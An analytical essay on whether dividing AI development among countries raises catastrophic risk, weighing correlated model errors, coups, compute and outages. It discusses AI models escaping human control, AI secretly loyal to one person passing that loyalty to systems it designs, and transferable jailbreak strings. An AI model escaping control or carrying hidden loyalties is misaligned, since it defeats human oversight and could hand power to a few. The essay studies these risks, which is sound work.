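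Which figure matters depends on how the models are used. If all three models screen orders for synthetic DNA and any one of them can stop a dangerous order, the order gets through only if all three fail, so three models are a hundred times safer than one. But if each model runs in a different country and any of them could escape human control, a single failure is enough, and three models are almost three times as dangerous as one.

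Real models also have flaws in common. Let π be the chance of a common fault that makes all three fail at once, and let *a* be each model's chance of failing on its own the rest of the time. The chance that all three fail is

π + (1 − π)*a*³

The table keeps each model's total chance of failure at 10% and changes only how much of it comes from the common fault.

| Chance of a common fault | All three fail | At least one fails |
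|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 2% | 2.1% | 24% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 19% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Common faults reduce the benefit of variety much faster than they reduce its danger. With a 2% chance of a fault common to all three systems, three DNA screeners are only about five times safer than one, but the chance that at least one of three models escapes control is barely lower than if their faults were independent.

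### How often do different models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. The most accurate models, which governments most want to own, are therefore the least likely to fail independently.

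Even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this in a study of 38 models by using the other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. The study also measured how differently two models write by compressing their answers together, since text with shared patterns takes up less space. The pairs that wrote most differently had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs, but still more than chance would produce.

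How often every model fails at once matters most for a backup, and agreement between pairs of models does not measure this. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured it directly with models from 21 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot. All 67 models failed the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, and a smaller group all failed the same 7.9% of a set of hard programming problems. On science questions, all the models tested failed together 12.7% of the time when they had to write their own answers, but almost never when they could choose from a list, perhaps because at least one of so many models was likely to guess correctly. These rates reflect only 17, five and ten questions that every model failed, and a mistake in an answer key would look like a shared failure. On a harder multiple-choice test, errors correlated almost as strongly between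 models from different developers (0.38) as between models from the same developer (0.40).

Forecasts show even stronger correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If *n* forecasts have errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging them is only as good as averaging

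*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts. The three models are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 when small models estimated quantities, which makes 30 answers from different models worth only 1.65 independent ones.

A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

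Many models have common ancestors. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 90% of about 109,000 models to 161 base models. Similar training data and distillation can also give models the same habits and flaws. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents handle tasks such as changing a flight booking. In its choice of optional tools and its reuse of their results, China's Kimi K2 in reasoning mode was slightly closer to Claude Sonnet 4.5 than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 was. It was not closer in the order of its steps. The similarity is consistent with distillation but does not prove it.

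A country could get more independence by training a model from scratch on its own data, but most national projects adapt a foreign model instead, and many run it on the same Nvidia chips. These projects probably provide much less protection from shared faults than you would expect from the number of countries involved.

The error figures come from test questions and forecasts, and catastrophic failures might be more or less similar across models than those errors are. The same attack can work on several models. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere devised strings of odd text that jailbroke open-weight models, and found that the strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard too.

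### Who could seize power?

Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could remove that restraint. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey only him. A developer could build AI that is secretly loyal to one person and passes this loyalty on to the systems it helps design. Or a few people could keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

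Forethought thinks the risk is significantly higher if only one project leads the field. Outsiders would then lack the skill to detect a secret loyalty, and many military systems might share the same weaknesses. It therefore advises governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to avoid merging developers unless a merger is needed to reduce other risks.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines such a merger. Combining Western projects would reduce racing among them, but it might provoke China to speed up. A single project would be easier to protect but also a more attractive target for spies. The paper's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls the question very uncertain.

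These arguments support having several developers, but dividing AI by country doesn't necessarily give anyone a choice of developer. Suppose ten countries each have one state-backed developer and ban foreign models. The world would have ten projects, but each citizen could use models from only one. A president who wanted an AI army secretly loyal to him would face no rival developer at home that could expose the plot, and no foreign inspectors. Such a world might have more coups than a world with one project, although each coup would at first give control of only one country.

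Fragmentation could also help one country dominate the others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy in which AI does all the work and builds more AI, so that growth gets faster as output rises. Its formula is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed. Suppose that *k* is 0.02 and that two blocs start with outputs of 2 and 1. After 20 years they produce 10 and about 1.7, so the larger bloc's lead has grown from twofold to sixfold.

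The smaller bloc could keep up by trading with the larger one or copying its technology. To prevent this, according to the paper, a country would need more than half of world output and a determined effort to stop its technology spreading. The paper suggests that the United States and its allies might manage this by extending their controls on AI chips. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much. RAND, an American research institute, notes that the debate over whether an early lead would last often relies on competing intuitions.

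Still, a country shut out by such barriers has a good reason to want its own AI. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that countries without frontier AI could permanently lose their economic and political leverage. Sovereign AI would spread power more evenly if several countries could build competitive systems, but barriers that preserve the leader's advantage would concentrate it.

### Does dividing AI slow it down?

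A developer with fewer chips must train smaller models or wait longer. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, so adding everyone else's would increase its total by a third. If capacity doubled every six months, the United States would reach that total alone in about two and a half months. Competition within the United States divides computing much more. If three American companies each had a third of the national total, merging would immediately give them the capacity that each would take nine and a half months to reach alone.

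Talent is also divided. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. But researchers can still study one another's papers and open models, and a single huge project might waste some of its talent. Forethought thinks extra bureaucracy and lost innovation could offset the speed gained by pooling chips.

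Rivalry could cancel the delay by attracting more money. In the example, the United States would need only a third more computing capacity to cancel it. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) links American dominance in AI to faster innovation, more infrastructure and deregulation. The National (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and other large technology companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. These companies also compete with one another, so it is unclear how much of this spending is due to rivalry with China. Closed foreign markets would reduce their income and leave them less to invest.

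Fragmentation therefore probably changes the leader's speed only a little, in either direction. Countries that lose access to advanced chips face a longer delay, which could hold back the spread of dangerous abilities for some months. That would help if governments used the time to prepare defences. But chip shortages and travel restrictions slow safety researchers too.

### Inspectors and backups

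A rival state has a reason to look for flaws that a friendly regulator might overlook. American and Chinese researchers have published weaknesses in models from each other's countries. Forethought expects companies to scrutinise their competitors for the same reason. But people can dismiss a rival's warning as propaganda, and a thorough test needs access to the model, which fragmentation often denies to foreigners.

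Separate systems can also keep an accident from spreading. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. China largely escaped because few organisations there used the company's software. But a faulty update from a popular Chinese supplier could do the same damage there.

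A hospital is safer with two AI suppliers than with one national supplier. If an AI service is down 0.5% of the time, the hospital loses it for about 44 hours a year. With an equally reliable, independent backup, both would be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of the downtime came from a shared cause, such as a failure at a data centre both services use, the hospital would have neither service for more than four hours a year. If the backup is foreign, a law banning foreign services would remove it. Protection from foreign competition might keep a weak domestic supplier in business, but a subsidy could do that without a ban.

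### Which effect is larger?

The table gives a rough judgement of how dividing each layer would change five risks. The word in brackets shows whether an entry rests mainly on measurements ("data") or mathematical models of races ("theory"), or on argument alone ("judgement").

| Risk | Chips and data centres | Models and services | Safety rules, tests and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Unclear (theory) | Slightly higher (theory) | Higher (theory) |
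| Misuse, such as designing a disease | Lower for a while (judgement) | Higher (data) | Higher (judgement) |
| War | Higher (judgement) | Little change (judgement) | Higher (judgement) |
| Seizure of power | Unclear (judgement) | Lower worldwide, higher in closed countries (judgement) | Higher (judgement) |
| Systemic failure, such as a global outage | Lower (judgement) | Slightly lower (data) | Higher (judgement) |

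Dividing the chip supply has the least certain effect. It keeps some countries from training or running dangerous models, but a country that falls behind might give up the race or take greater risks. It also leaves the great powers with less trade to lose in a war.

The entry for misuse of models relies on the Seoul study, which found that national adaptations of Llama had weaker safeguards than the original. The models in that study were small and are now old. The data on systemic failure are much better, but they suggest that separate models provide only modest protection.

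Dividing safety work among governments has very little benefit. Using different tests does help, because an unsafe model that passed a single standard test would pass everywhere. But governments can use different tests and still share the results.

On balance, fragmentation probably raises the risk of catastrophe. A single failure anywhere could be enough to lose control of an AI system or release an engineered disease, so each additional capable developer adds danger. Variety often helps only when systems fail independently, and common flaws have already removed much of that independence. Countries can also have a choice of models without putting up barriers against one another.

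Most of the table is judgement, and someone who fears a seizure of power more than a loss of control could reasonably disagree. Researchers at Forethought put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, and accept that a higher estimate could change their preference for several projects. They want competition between developers who can expose one another and sell to the same customers, but closed national markets would prevent much of it.
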